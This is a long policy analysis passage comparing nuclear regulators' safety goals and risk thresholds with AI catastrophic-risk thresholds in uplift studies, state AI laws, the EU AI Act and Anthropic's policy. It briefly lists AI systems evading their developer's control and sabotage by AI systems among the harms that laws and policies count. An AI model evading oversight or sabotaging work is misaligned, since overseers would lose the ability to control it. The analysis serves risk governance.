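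The researchers set two criteria in advance. For ability, at least 10 percent of the ratings had to put the model's instruction at the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. For uplift, the model had to improve some aspect of both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount that was at least a tenth of the rating scale.

| Area | Expert-level ratings | Passed the ability criterion | Passed the uplift criterion |
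|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | Yes | No |
| Biological | 19% | Yes | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | Yes | No |

The model would have raised concern in all four areas if judged on ability alone, but in only one if judged on uplift. After Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse, the model no longer exceeded the criteria in a repeat of the test. However, the uplift criterion was strict. In the chemical area, the model improved some practical aspects of revised plans but not of new ones, so the result counted as no uplift. The uplift results are also a proxy for harm, because they rest on experts' opinions of plans that nobody carried out.

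Both the Amazon study and the laboratory trial tested beginners. A model might help a trained biologist more, because a specialist can spot its errors and ask better questions. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials of uplift for experts, and says nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world. Developers may also miss uplift by testing their models one at a time, because a user can take each question to whichever model answers it best. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, pointed out that several models could together exceed a danger level that none of them reaches alone.

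Trials are also slow. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) looked at medicine, where researchers have run many trials, and found that the median randomized trial of a language model tested a model that was 21 months old when the results came out. The Active Site trial was quicker, with results six months after it ended, but the models its participants used were out of date by then. GovAI would like a new trial every six months.

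Written tests greatly overstated the uplift that 2025 models gave beginners in the laboratory. The laboratory results may understate uplift for experts, or for anyone using late-2026 models. A developer that set a threshold today using the ratio of 0.8 from the Active Site trial would be relying on nine successes and on models that most users have since replaced.

### From uplift to harm

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful biological attacks as extremely rare and notes that people who want to carry one out seldom have the skills. Experts disagree about how to interpret this. Extra skill in the population makes little difference if hardly anyone wants to commit such an attack, but if lack of skill has stopped the few who do, the historical record will understate the danger from a model that supplies that skill.

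A second disagreement concerns the number of steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that a weapon requires many things to go right in sequence, so help with some of them leaves the overall odds extremely low. Seven steps that each have a 50 percent chance of success give

0.5<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.8 percent.

If a model makes two of the seven steps certain, the chance of success rises to 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3.1 percent, which is still low but four times as high as before. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success would rise from 7.5 to 27 percent. Olvera's argument is a good reason to expect any one attempt to fail, but it is less reassuring about the total risk, which also depends on how many people try.

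Records of actual misuse could in principle show how well test scores predict harm, and for some harms they help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranian operators' social media comments seemed to attract little attention. Although the campaigns used similar tools, a test of how well a model writes propaganda would not have predicted which would do better.

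Such reports cover only the misuse that a company detected on its own service, so they leave out people who escaped notice and people who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers. They also seldom include how well the attackers would have done without AI, which is needed to estimate uplift. Companies may also fail to look for some kinds of misuse, since most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

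For biological catastrophes there are no cases to learn from. Transformer's article found no AI-enabled biological attack to report. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* likewise found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project by itself or released a pathogen. This is good news, but a short record without attacks says little about a rare event. If attacks occur at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

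e<sup>−rT</sup>,

which falls below 5 percent only when r is greater than about 3 ÷ T. Three years without an attack would therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above one a year. To show in the same way that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 per year, the limit that NRC staff use for core damage, would take about 30,000 years without an attack.

Risk modellers get from test scores to expected harm by using expert estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Hacking, fraud and propaganda incidents are common enough to check some of those estimates, and the evidence so far suggests that ability overstates harm, since many attempts fail or go unnoticed. For catastrophic attacks, the lack of incidents is consistent with both a negligible risk and one far above what the NRC would accept from a reactor, so nobody can yet tell whether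 the proxies overstate or understate the risk.

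## Injuries, land contamination and costs that thresholds leave out

The NRC's health objectives limit only the risk of death near a nuclear plant, so a plant can meet them while posing a serious risk of non-fatal injuries, mass evacuation, the loss of farmland for decades, and enormous expense. Even a perfect prediction of deaths would miss these harms. The same objection applies to any AI threshold that counts some kinds of harm and omits others.

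Defenders of these thresholds usually reply that the omitted harms have the same causes as the deaths, so limiting deaths also limits the other harms. This is partly true for reactors, and the NRC has argued about it for more than forty years.

### Deaths, evacuations and costs in three accidents

The three best-known accidents at nuclear power plants killed few people quickly and displaced a great many.

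| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within months from radiation or explosions | None | About 30 | None |
| People who left their homes | About 140,000, most of them briefly | About 350,000, most of them for good | More than 150,000, many of them for years |
| Cost | About $1 billion to clean up the plant | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $190 billion, by the Japanese government's 2016 estimate |

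*Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites an estimate that Chernobyl cost the Soviet Union more than three times what it had gained from all its other nuclear power plants since 1954.

Some of the harm to health would not count towards the NRC's objectives, because its calculations cover only deaths from radiation. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer in people exposed as children to radiation from Chernobyl. The radiation caused many of these cases, but only 15 of the patients had died. At Fukushima, the evacuation itself killed people, especially elderly people moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. The prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of the disaster and its aftermath.

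The arithmetic of the health objectives shows how much they could permit. Suppose that an accident like Fukushima gives the average person within 10 miles a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying of cancer (an invented figure) and kills nobody promptly. The cancer limit of 2 in a million per year then permits such an accident at each reactor with a frequency of

2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−4</sup> = 0.02 per year,

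or once in 50 years. A country with 100 reactors, slightly more than the United States has, could expect two a year. At Fukushima's prices that would cost $380 billion and displace 300,000 people annually, while every plant met its health objectives. No government would accept this, so the objectives can't be a sufficient limit by themselves.

### Early proposals to count land and money

In its 1980 proposal for the first safety goals, the NRC's advisory committee discussed the loss of an important aquifer or rich farmland but proposed no limit because it had no sound basis for one, according to NRC's history. It addressed economic losses through a spending test instead. Owners would spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death, up to $5 million to prevent an early death, and up to twice the expected reduction in economic losses. The committee doubled the last figure because estimates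 of damage were uncertain, some losses had no price, and it preferred preventing damage to repairing it.

Two employees of General Atomic, a reactor company, went further in 1981 and proposed a limit on property damage. They drew a line on a graph of frequency against cost, in keeping with what insurers would cover at the time: at most about $300 million for an accident with a frequency of around 1 in 100,000 per year. Along the line, an accident that cost ten times as much had to be ten times rarer, so the product stayed the same:

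10<sup>−5</sup> × $300 million = $3,000 per reactor-year.

That is about $8,000 in 2016 dollars. Under this standard, a $190 billion accident would be acceptable only once in about 24 million reactor-years.

The NRC's 1983 trial policy priced each person-rem, a dose of one rem to one person, at $1,000, and staff used this figure to judge whether safety improvements were worth their cost. In 1985 a steering group of senior NRC staff concluded that the price was high enough to cover property damage and other losses outside the plant as well as harm to health. The group wanted the safety goals to exclude losses beyond the economic value of farmland, lakes, endangered species, burial grounds and parks, because such losses were too hard to quantify.

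Pricing radiation dose accounts for economic losses only if those losses rise with the dose. But after an accident, authorities reduce the dose by keeping people off contaminated land. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) reports that NRC's risk studies assumed people would have to leave if they would otherwise receive more than 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. A stricter standard would close more land, so the economic loss would grow while the lower dose reduced the calculated cost of the harm.

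The final policy of August 1986 set no goal for land or property, although the Chernobyl accident had happened only four months earlier.

### The proposals of 1997 to 2001

NRC's staff returned to the idea when they considered revising the policy. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, Callan (1997), then NRC's executive director, pointed out that the policy had no goal for contaminated land, which Chernobyl had shown could be a major consequence for society. Callan also noted that Commissioner Bernthal had objected in 1986 to judging the risk to society by the risk to an average individual.

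A year later, Callan (1998) set out the arguments for and against a land contamination goal in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, but made no recommendation. Contamination on this scale was arguably unique to nuclear power among the ways of generating electricity, yet the policy compared nuclear power with its competitors only on risks to life and health. A goal would also make it clear that the Commission cared about contamination. But it might seem to draw attention away from public health, and staff would have to reconcile it with their rules for cost-benefit analysis, which already included evacuation, property damage, lost crops and land cleanup.

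His successor, Travers, advised against a numerical goal because the available tools were poor at predicting contamination far from a plant, and most plants' risk assessments had not calculated it. This reason is weaker than it appears, because analysts already need to predict contamination to estimate cancer deaths. The same paper reports that after a large release, contaminated ground and food account for a significant portion of the population's total dose. The argument is stronger at long distances, because contamination may spread beyond the 10 miles that the cancer objective covers.

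Travers proposed adding a sentence to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor safety goal policy that there be "no adverse impact on the environment". The Commission rejected it in June 2000 (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*) and preferred to say that the agency would consider the need to minimise such impacts in its decisions. No power plant could have met the proposed sentence if the agency took it literally, and the replacement set no requirement for plants to meet. The Commission never issued the revised policy.

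### The review after Fukushima

In August 2012, seventeen months after the Fukushima accident, the NRC's staff gave the Commission three options. It could keep its existing treatment of economic losses, update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore larger changes, which might include a policy on property damage outside the plant, structured like the safety goals. The advisory committee supported exploring the larger changes, but three of its members preferred to update the guidance, partly because that would correct inconsistencies in the existing approach and keep regulation stable.

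In March 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose to update the guidance, stating that economic consequences "should not be treated as equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection of public health and safety. The distinction matters because the NRC must require whatever is needed for adequate protection, but it can usually order further improvements to existing plants only if they would substantially increase safety and justify their cost.

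Staff consider land contamination mainly when they compare a proposal's costs and benefits. Before that, they usually screen the proposal by how much it would reduce the frequency of core damage and by how well the containment would perform. A proposal to make used-fuel pools safer might change neither, and could fail the screening before anyone estimated how much contamination it would prevent. The Commission's distinction is a reasonable way to rank harms, since a life matters more than a building, but it doesn't explain why the lower-ranking harm should have no limit.

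Outside researchers have continued to propose a goal that covers losses other than deaths. In *Insights into the Societal Risk of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents* (2017), Richard Denning and Vinod Mubayi put a money value on the relocation, lost farmland and other disruption that accidents cause. They compared this risk with the risk from hurricanes and other disasters in the United States, and discussed a possible goal for the NRC based on that comparison. The health objectives already compare deaths from reactors with deaths from other causes, and such a goal would apply the same reasoning to these other losses.

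### How far a limit on core damage covers the other harms

The best answer to the objection is that NRC staff supplement the health objectives with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on core damage, which applies whether or not anyone would die. With 100 reactors exactly at that limit, core damage would occur about once a century. If every such accident cost as much as Fukushima, the average cost would be $1.9 billion a year, compared with $380 billion in the earlier example. The core damage limit is a surrogate for the health objectives, but it also limits harm that they leave out.

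The Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed the same figure partly for economic reasons. In 1996 the advisory committee recommended making the core damage limit a fundamental goal alongside the health objectives. It warned that a limit derived from the health objectives could be above 1 in 1,000 per year. At that frequency, 100 reactors would have a core damage accident every ten years on average.

Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, listed arguments on both sides in 1997. In its favor, the NRC already treated the limit as a goal in practice, and the limit reflected the principle of having several independent layers of protection. Against it, several operating plants did not meet the limit by their own assessments, and it was harder to justify in terms of society's interests than a limit on deaths. Callan added that the public might understand it more easily than the health objectives, and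 that it avoided uncertainty about what happens after a core melts. But some plants that met the health objectives would no longer count as safe enough. Industry representatives similarly complained at a 1999 workshop that promoting the surrogates would create a new and much more conservative safety goal.

In 2000, Travers suggested a compromise that would make preventing severe core damage a goal stated in words and keep the number subordinate. The Commission rejected even this. Staff kept using the limit, but it never became a goal in its own right.

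Relaxing the limit would therefore weaken the protection of land and property. If the limit exists only to protect health, it could be relaxed to 5 in 10,000, as the calculation from cancer deaths showed. That would permit five times as many accidents and, other things being equal, five times the contamination and cost.

The electricity industry's goals show that financial losses can justify a stricter limit than deaths do. For new reactors, the Electric Power Research Institute adopted a core damage goal of 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times stricter than NRC's, and called it an investment protection goal. NRC welcomed the goal but declined to require it. Chauncey Starr of the same institute had argued in 1981 that protecting owners' finances might often require more safety than protecting public health did. He thought regulators should therefore concentrate on measures that protect the public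 but not the plant, such as containment and remote sites. Owners' own losses give them a strong reason to keep the core intact, but less reason to spend money on protecting other people's land.

#### When the protection fails

The condition for a surrogate to limit deaths also works for money. If L is the limit on core damage, d<sub>max</sub> the highest average loss from such an accident, and B<sub>max</sub> the highest yearly loss from everything else at the plant, a limit D on the expected yearly loss holds for certain if

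L × d<sub>max</sub> + B<sub>max</sub> ≤ D.

NRC has never set D, so nobody can say whether a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 is strict enough. With d<sub>max</sub> at $190 billion, the first term is $19 million per reactor-year, more than 2,000 times what General Atomic's line would permit. Good containment would make d much smaller, but a core damage limit doesn't require it. Callan warned that a plant with poor containment could meet both the limit and the health objectives.

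The limit on large early releases closes only part of this gap, because it covers only releases that occur before people have left. If a containment fails after two days and everyone nearby has gone, the release does not count toward the early release frequency but still contaminates the land. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where the authorities ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March and the releases that contaminated most of the land came three days later.

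Accidents in used-fuel pools, which are part of B, can also contaminate land. Lochbaum objects that the plants' risk assessments covered only damage to the core.

Some safety measures reduce deaths and do nothing for the other harms, or make them worse:

| Measure | Deaths from radiation | Land lost and economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable cooling of the core | Fall | Fall |
| Stronger containment | Fall | Fall |
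| Faster evacuation | Fall | Hardly change |
| Stricter dose limit for returning home | Fall | Rise |

Deaths and contamination may go together across past accidents, yet a regulator who reduces deaths through better evacuation has done nothing for the land.

Injuries can also vary independently of deaths. In 1982 Sandia National Laboratory estimated what would happen at each American plant if the core melted and the containment failed. Lochbaum reproduces the results for 18 plants, including these:

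| Plant | Early deaths | Injuries | Later cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont Yankee | 7,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Fermi, Michigan | 8,000 | 340,000 | 13,000 |
| Salem, New Jersey | 100,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 |

Vermont Yankee and Fermi would rate almost the same under a limit based on early deaths, although an accident at Fermi would injure more than a hundred times as many people. Across all 18 plants, the rank correlation between early deaths and injuries is about 0.43, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the plants in the same order. The estimates use the 1980 population and assume a very severe release, so they are a poor guide to the size of a likely accident today, but they are still good evidence that the ratio of injuries to deaths is not fixed.

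### What AI laws and policies count as catastrophic

The main American laws on frontier AI cover more kinds of harm than the NRC's health objectives do. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally had a different definition, which used a figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, has the same definition as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

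| | Deaths and injuries | Money | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's health objectives | Deaths near the plant | Not counted | Accidents and, for cancer, routine operation |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One incident, of a listed kind |
| EU AI Act and its Code | No number | No number | Significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society |
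| Anthropic's policy | No number | No number | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

The California and New York figures define which risks developers have to address but don't limit how probable those risks may be, so they are only half of a risk threshold.

Under SB 53, harm is catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident. An earlier draft also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If criminals used a model to defraud 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but none of the frauds would qualify as catastrophic if each were a separate incident. The draft's wording could have covered the whole scheme. The California Assembly's analysis shows that the draft also set its casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths or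 serious injuries and referred to "damage to rights in money or property". The final law has a lower casualty threshold but may be narrower about financial losses.

The thresholds also don't combine deaths and property damage. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million in property would fall below both, while one that hurt nobody and destroyed $1.1 billion in property would count.

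The model must also have done one of three things, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. An attack directed by a hacker who uses the model for advice does not clearly fit any of these. The law also excludes harm from information that is already public, harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

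The EU's definition covers the widest range of harm. The AI Act defines systemic risk by effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. It also requires developers to report serious harm to property or the environment as a serious incident. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on how much harm is acceptable. The Code has developers define their risk tiers mainly by capabilities, so their thresholds can still be narrower than the Act's definition.

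Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning instead of adopting a legal definition. Its policy comes closest to specifying an amount of harm in a footnote that compares the possible consequences of novel weapons with those of COVID-19. An attack that killed 60 people would count under SB 53 but probably not under the plain meaning.

None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for people displaced, land lost, private data exposed or hospital treatment delayed. One defence is that other rules can cover what a catastrophe threshold omits. Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, and Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. This division is sound as long as another rule does cover the harm. For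 incidents that fall between an ordinary fraud and a billion-dollar loss, there may be no rule based on the total harm.

### The categories Anthropic dropped

According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's 2024 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2026 the company removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to hacking from the policy, and added sabotage by AI systems. The old policy had listed hacking as a capability under active assessment, but never as a formal category. GovAI found no explanation for the removals in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

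Whether a policy should cover radiological weapons depends on which harms it counts. A bomb that scattered radioactive material over a city centre would probably kill few people, but it could close the area for years and cost billions of dollars. A policy that counts property damage therefore has more reason to cover these weapons than one limited to existential threats. SB 53 includes radiological weapons by name.

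Amazon's study found uplift only in the radiological area, which a developer testing uplift only for chemical and biological weapons would have missed. This is evidence that a model can help with a radiological weapon without crossing the chemical or biological threshold, so dropping the radiological category could leave that risk undetected. The result comes from one model and a strict criterion, but it shows that developers can't safely substitute one category for another without a test.

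### Whether other harms from AI follow the counted ones

More capable models tend to be better at many things, so a model that can help with a catastrophic attack will often be better at fraud and smaller attacks too. To that extent, crossing a capability threshold is also a warning of harms the threshold doesn't cover. Whether the threshold also reduces those harms depends on what the developer does after a model crosses it.

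Withholding a model prevents all misuse of it. Better security against theft also reduces many kinds of misuse, because a thief who never gets the model can't use it for fraud or weapons. A filter that blocks questions about weapons reduces only the harm from weapons. Suppose a model without safeguards would cause an average of 100 deaths a year through weapons and $500 million in losses through fraud. A filter that prevents nine-tenths of the weapons harm would reduce the deaths to 10 a year but leave the fraud losses at $500 million. If the developer then releases the model to twice as many people because it has passed its threshold, the fraud losses may double.

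Anthropic's protections at its threshold for known weapons include filters and access controls aimed at dangerous requests, and security controls that protect the model itself. The filters probably do little about harms they don't target.

Other harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. A cheap model below every capability threshold can still write convincing scam messages, and if hundreds of millions of people can use it, the total loss may exceed that from a stronger model with few users. Like contamination from a used-fuel pool, such losses occur without the event that the threshold is based on.

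Anthropic's threshold for automated research may be the closest equivalent in AI to a limit on core damage. Very fast progress could bring on the other listed threats, so this threshold would apply before many different harms occur, much as a limit on core damage applies before both deaths and contamination. But the safeguards Anthropic recommends at that point are still meant to prevent catastrophic harm. They would reduce fraud, lost privacy and other smaller harms only incidentally.

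## Whether a threshold should guide a decision or settle it

A threshold's failure to cover some harms matters less when the people using it also consider other evidence. A nuclear regulator who looks at a plant's containment as well as its core damage estimate can act on what the estimate misses, unless the rules require approval of every plant whose estimate is below a fixed figure.

A threshold such as a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year can serve as a trigger, a guideline or a binding limit. If it is a trigger, a plant with a higher estimate gets a closer study, which may show that the plant is fine. If it is a guideline, the regulator weighs it with other evidence, so a plant slightly above it may pass and one below it may fail. If it is a binding limit, a plant above it cannot operate, however good the other evidence is.

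The EU's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is mostly a trigger, because a developer above it can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In Seoul, AI companies promised not to deploy models whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, which would make those thresholds limits.

The more a decision depends on a threshold, the more harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary study takes up some analysts' time, but an unnecessary refusal can block a company's power plant or product, which gives the company a strong reason to get the threshold changed.

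### How the NRC judges a change to a plant

The NRC uses its limits on core damage and early release as guidelines when the owner of a water-cooled plant asks to change the terms of its licence, for instance to test some valves less often. The method is in Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose third revision is NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Staff expect a change to satisfy five principles:

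1. It complies with the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins between what equipment can withstand and what an accident would demand of it.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects.

Core damage frequency and LERF come in only when staff judge whether an increase in risk is small. The guide has three regions for each:

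| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in LERF, per year | What NRC normally does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for LERF |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not consider it |

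A change has to pass on both measures. If a plant's total appears to be well above the guideline, staff want the owner to look for ways to reduce it, even when the proposed increase is very small.

The largest increase that NRC would normally consider is a tenth of the guideline for the plant's total. With the 4-in-1,000 chance of cancer death that NRC used to justify its core damage limit, an increase of 1 in 100,000 adds

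10<sup>−5</sup> × 0.004 = 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>

to a neighbour's yearly risk, or 2 percent of what the health objective permits. The NRC could in theory have let owners give up all the safety they had beyond adequate protection. It chose the stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

The boundaries between the regions are "intentionally blurry", and the review becomes more intensive as a result approaches a boundary. An owner whose result is slightly too high can argue that the calculation was pessimistic or left out a benefit. However, the boundaries are firm for changes that NRC lets owners approve themselves. If the result exceeds the guideline, the owner can't approve the change and has to make its case to NRC.

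### A longer repair time for a generator

An invented example shows how the principles work together. A plant has two diesel generators to power its cooling pumps if the electricity grid fails. The owner wants more time for repairs, which would put one generator out of service for an average of ten more days a year while the reactor is running. According to the plant's risk assessment, the core damage frequency is 4 in 100,000 per year with both generators available and 20 in 100,000 while one is out. The change therefore adds

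(20 − 4) × 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per year.

The increase in accident frequency, 4.4 in a million, is in the middle region, so the plant's total matters. That total is still below 5 in 100,000, well within the guideline. If one in twenty of the additional accidents led to a large early release, the large early release frequency (LERF) would rise by 2.2 in 10 million, which is also in the middle region. A total LERF of 3 in a million would be low enough.

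The numbers meet the thresholds, but staff would also want to know what happens under other reasonable assumptions. If the grid takes longer to recover than the analysts assumed, the core damage frequency with a generator out might be 45 in 100,000. The change would then add about 11 in a million, which is a larger increase than the NRC normally considers. Defence in depth is also a concern, because one more failure during a repair could leave the plant without emergency power.

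The owner could offer to bring in a temporary generator for long repairs. If this reduced the frequency during a repair to 8 in 100,000, or 15 in 100,000 on the pessimistic assumption, the change would add 1.1 or 3.0 in a million, both acceptable. But the NRC prefers permanent equipment to measures that depend on people carrying out a procedure, so the owner would have to show that it wasn't relying too heavily on the temporary generator.

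After approval, the owner would track how often the generators failed and how long repairs took. If repairs took thirty extra days a year instead of ten, the increase in risk would be three times what the NRC had approved.

Small increases also add up. A hundred changes that each added just under 1 in a million would use up nearly all of the guideline of 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore expects owners to track the cumulative effect. Owners who combine several changes in one request also can't offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

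### Uncertainty that an average can't settle

Because NRC goes by the mean of an uncertain estimate, unlikely but bad possibilities carry some weight. Suppose analysts think there is a 90 percent chance that a change adds 2 in a million to the core damage frequency and a 10 percent chance that it adds 50 in a million. The mean is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 in a million,

more than three times the likelier value. NRC could still approve the change, despite the one-in-ten chance that the true increase is five times the most it would normally consider.

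Even the mean is easy to get wrong. Imagine that cooling fails only if two identical pumps both fail. The analysts think it equally likely that pumps of this type fail 1 time in 1,000 or 19 times in 1,000, so the mean is 10 in 1,000. Squaring this gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But because the pumps are identical, either both have the low failure rate or both have the high one, and the correct mean is

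(0.001<sup>2</sup> + 0.019<sup>2</sup>) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>,

nearly twice as much. NRC expects analysts to account for this effect unless they can show that it doesn't matter to the decision.

Mean values work reasonably well for uncertain inputs such as failure rates. They work less well when experts disagree about the model itself, for example about how operators behave in an emergency. In those cases, the NRC expects plant owners to try reasonable alternative assumptions, such as the slower grid recovery in the generator example.

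The hardest uncertainty to deal with comes from what the risk model leaves out, because nobody can calculate the size of a risk that nobody has analysed. Some assessments omit accidents during shutdown or certain natural hazards, and the NRC acknowledges that analysts have no method for calculating how a company's organisation affects risk. Defence in depth is the main protection against such gaps. For example, a containment structure can hold back radioactive material even if nobody foresaw the cause of the accident.

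### The test for costly new requirements

NRC also uses numbers to guide decisions about backfits, which are improvements it orders at existing plants. Most backfits must substantially increase safety, but the Commission has never set a figure for that increase, so staff usually apply a screening test, described in NRC's history of the safety goals.

Under the reactor safety test, a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per year is clearly substantial. The test also calls for greater attention if the chance that the containment fails early or is bypassed after core damage is above one in ten. Depending on the result, staff may compare costs and benefits or refer the proposal to managers. An office director can decide that the test doesn't apply, and the Commission allows qualitative arguments for an improvement.

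This flexibility is necessary. The plant in the generator example has a core damage frequency of about 4 in 100,000, so even eliminating core damage would not reduce the frequency by 1 in 10,000. The test also favours the status quo. NRC may let an owner add nearly 1 in 100,000 to a plant's core damage frequency, but removing the same amount later might not count as substantial. Owners benefit from stable requirements, and NRC has more reason to be careful about what it approves.

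### Why the NRC kept its numbers from becoming limits

The 1986 policy allowed staff to consider the safety goals in a licensing decision, but not as the sole basis for it. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk assessment results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Staff could use limits on core damage and containment failure as a basis for guidance but could not impose them on plants. The advisory committee had similarly recommended that NRC use the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, and judge each plant by whether it complied with the regulations.

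By April 2000 most of the committee wanted to go further and proposed upper limits at ten times the guidelines, about 1 in 1,000 per year for core damage and 1 in 10,000 per year for a large early release of radioactive material. A plant above either limit would have to take immediate corrective action. Three members dissented, and the Commission thought the idea premature.

When the commissioners voted that June on the policy changes Travers had proposed, Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, opposed making the core damage figure a fundamental goal. He wrote that analysts could manipulate such figures through subtle changes in assumptions, and that they might "tweak" their models to comply if people treated the figures as limits. Another commissioner, Nils Diaz, wanted the policy to state that the goals were not limits.

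Analysts could bring a plant under a binding limit by tweaking one assumption. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the plant's core damage frequency is 11 in 100,000. Of this, 6 in 100,000 comes from accidents in which operators fail to start a backup pump, which the analysts assumed would happen 3 times in 100. If they assume 2 times in 100 instead, that part falls to 4 in 100,000 and the total to 9 in 100,000. The plant now complies, although nothing in it has changed. Real emergencies are so rare that an inspector would struggle to prove the new assumption wrong. Under the guideline, the owner would gain less from the tweak, because both results are close enough to the boundary to attract scrutiny.

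### Part 53

In 2024 the Commission refused to make the health objectives a condition of a licence for new kinds of reactor, which was consistent with its 1990 decision. The final rule, NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. Applicants can still use the older licensing rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

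Part 53 requires a measure of the plant's overall risk and an objective for it, but lets each applicant propose both. Some commenters asked NRC to replace this requirement with a general duty to assure adequate protection, and one called the requirement a "back-door" return of the health objectives. NRC kept it, explaining that the risk measure is one of many elements in its review and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". In August 2026 NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on which measures and objectives its staff would accept. The guide may answer part of White's complaint that the 2024 draft had little about how to justify them.

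The overall risk figure therefore remains a guideline, but the calculation behind it now affects more decisions. Risk assessment mostly supplements other analysis under the older rules. *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes it as central, under Part 53, to classifying equipment by its importance to safety and to planning for emergencies and security. An optimistic assumption could benefit an applicant in several of these decisions at once.

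NRC also removed a fixed number from the rule. The draft would have required NRC approval for plant changes that reduced a safety margin by 25 percent. A commenter warned that designers might avoid a review by choosing how much margin to build in or claim. NRC agreed that a specific figure could cause problems and left the matter to guidance.

An executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for safety assessments where feasible. NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, put the definitions in the regulations and the numbers in draft guidance, so that applicants could justify a different approach without an exemption. But the proposal would also let owners use risk calculations to show that a change increases risk only minimally, which is part of the test for making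 changes without NRC's approval. In those cases, a number calculated by the owner would come close to settling the decision.

### Anthropic drops its implied pause

Anthropic has also moved away from binding thresholds. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced version 2.2 on February 24, 2026, removed the implied commitment to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did, but turned some of the stronger safeguards it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry.

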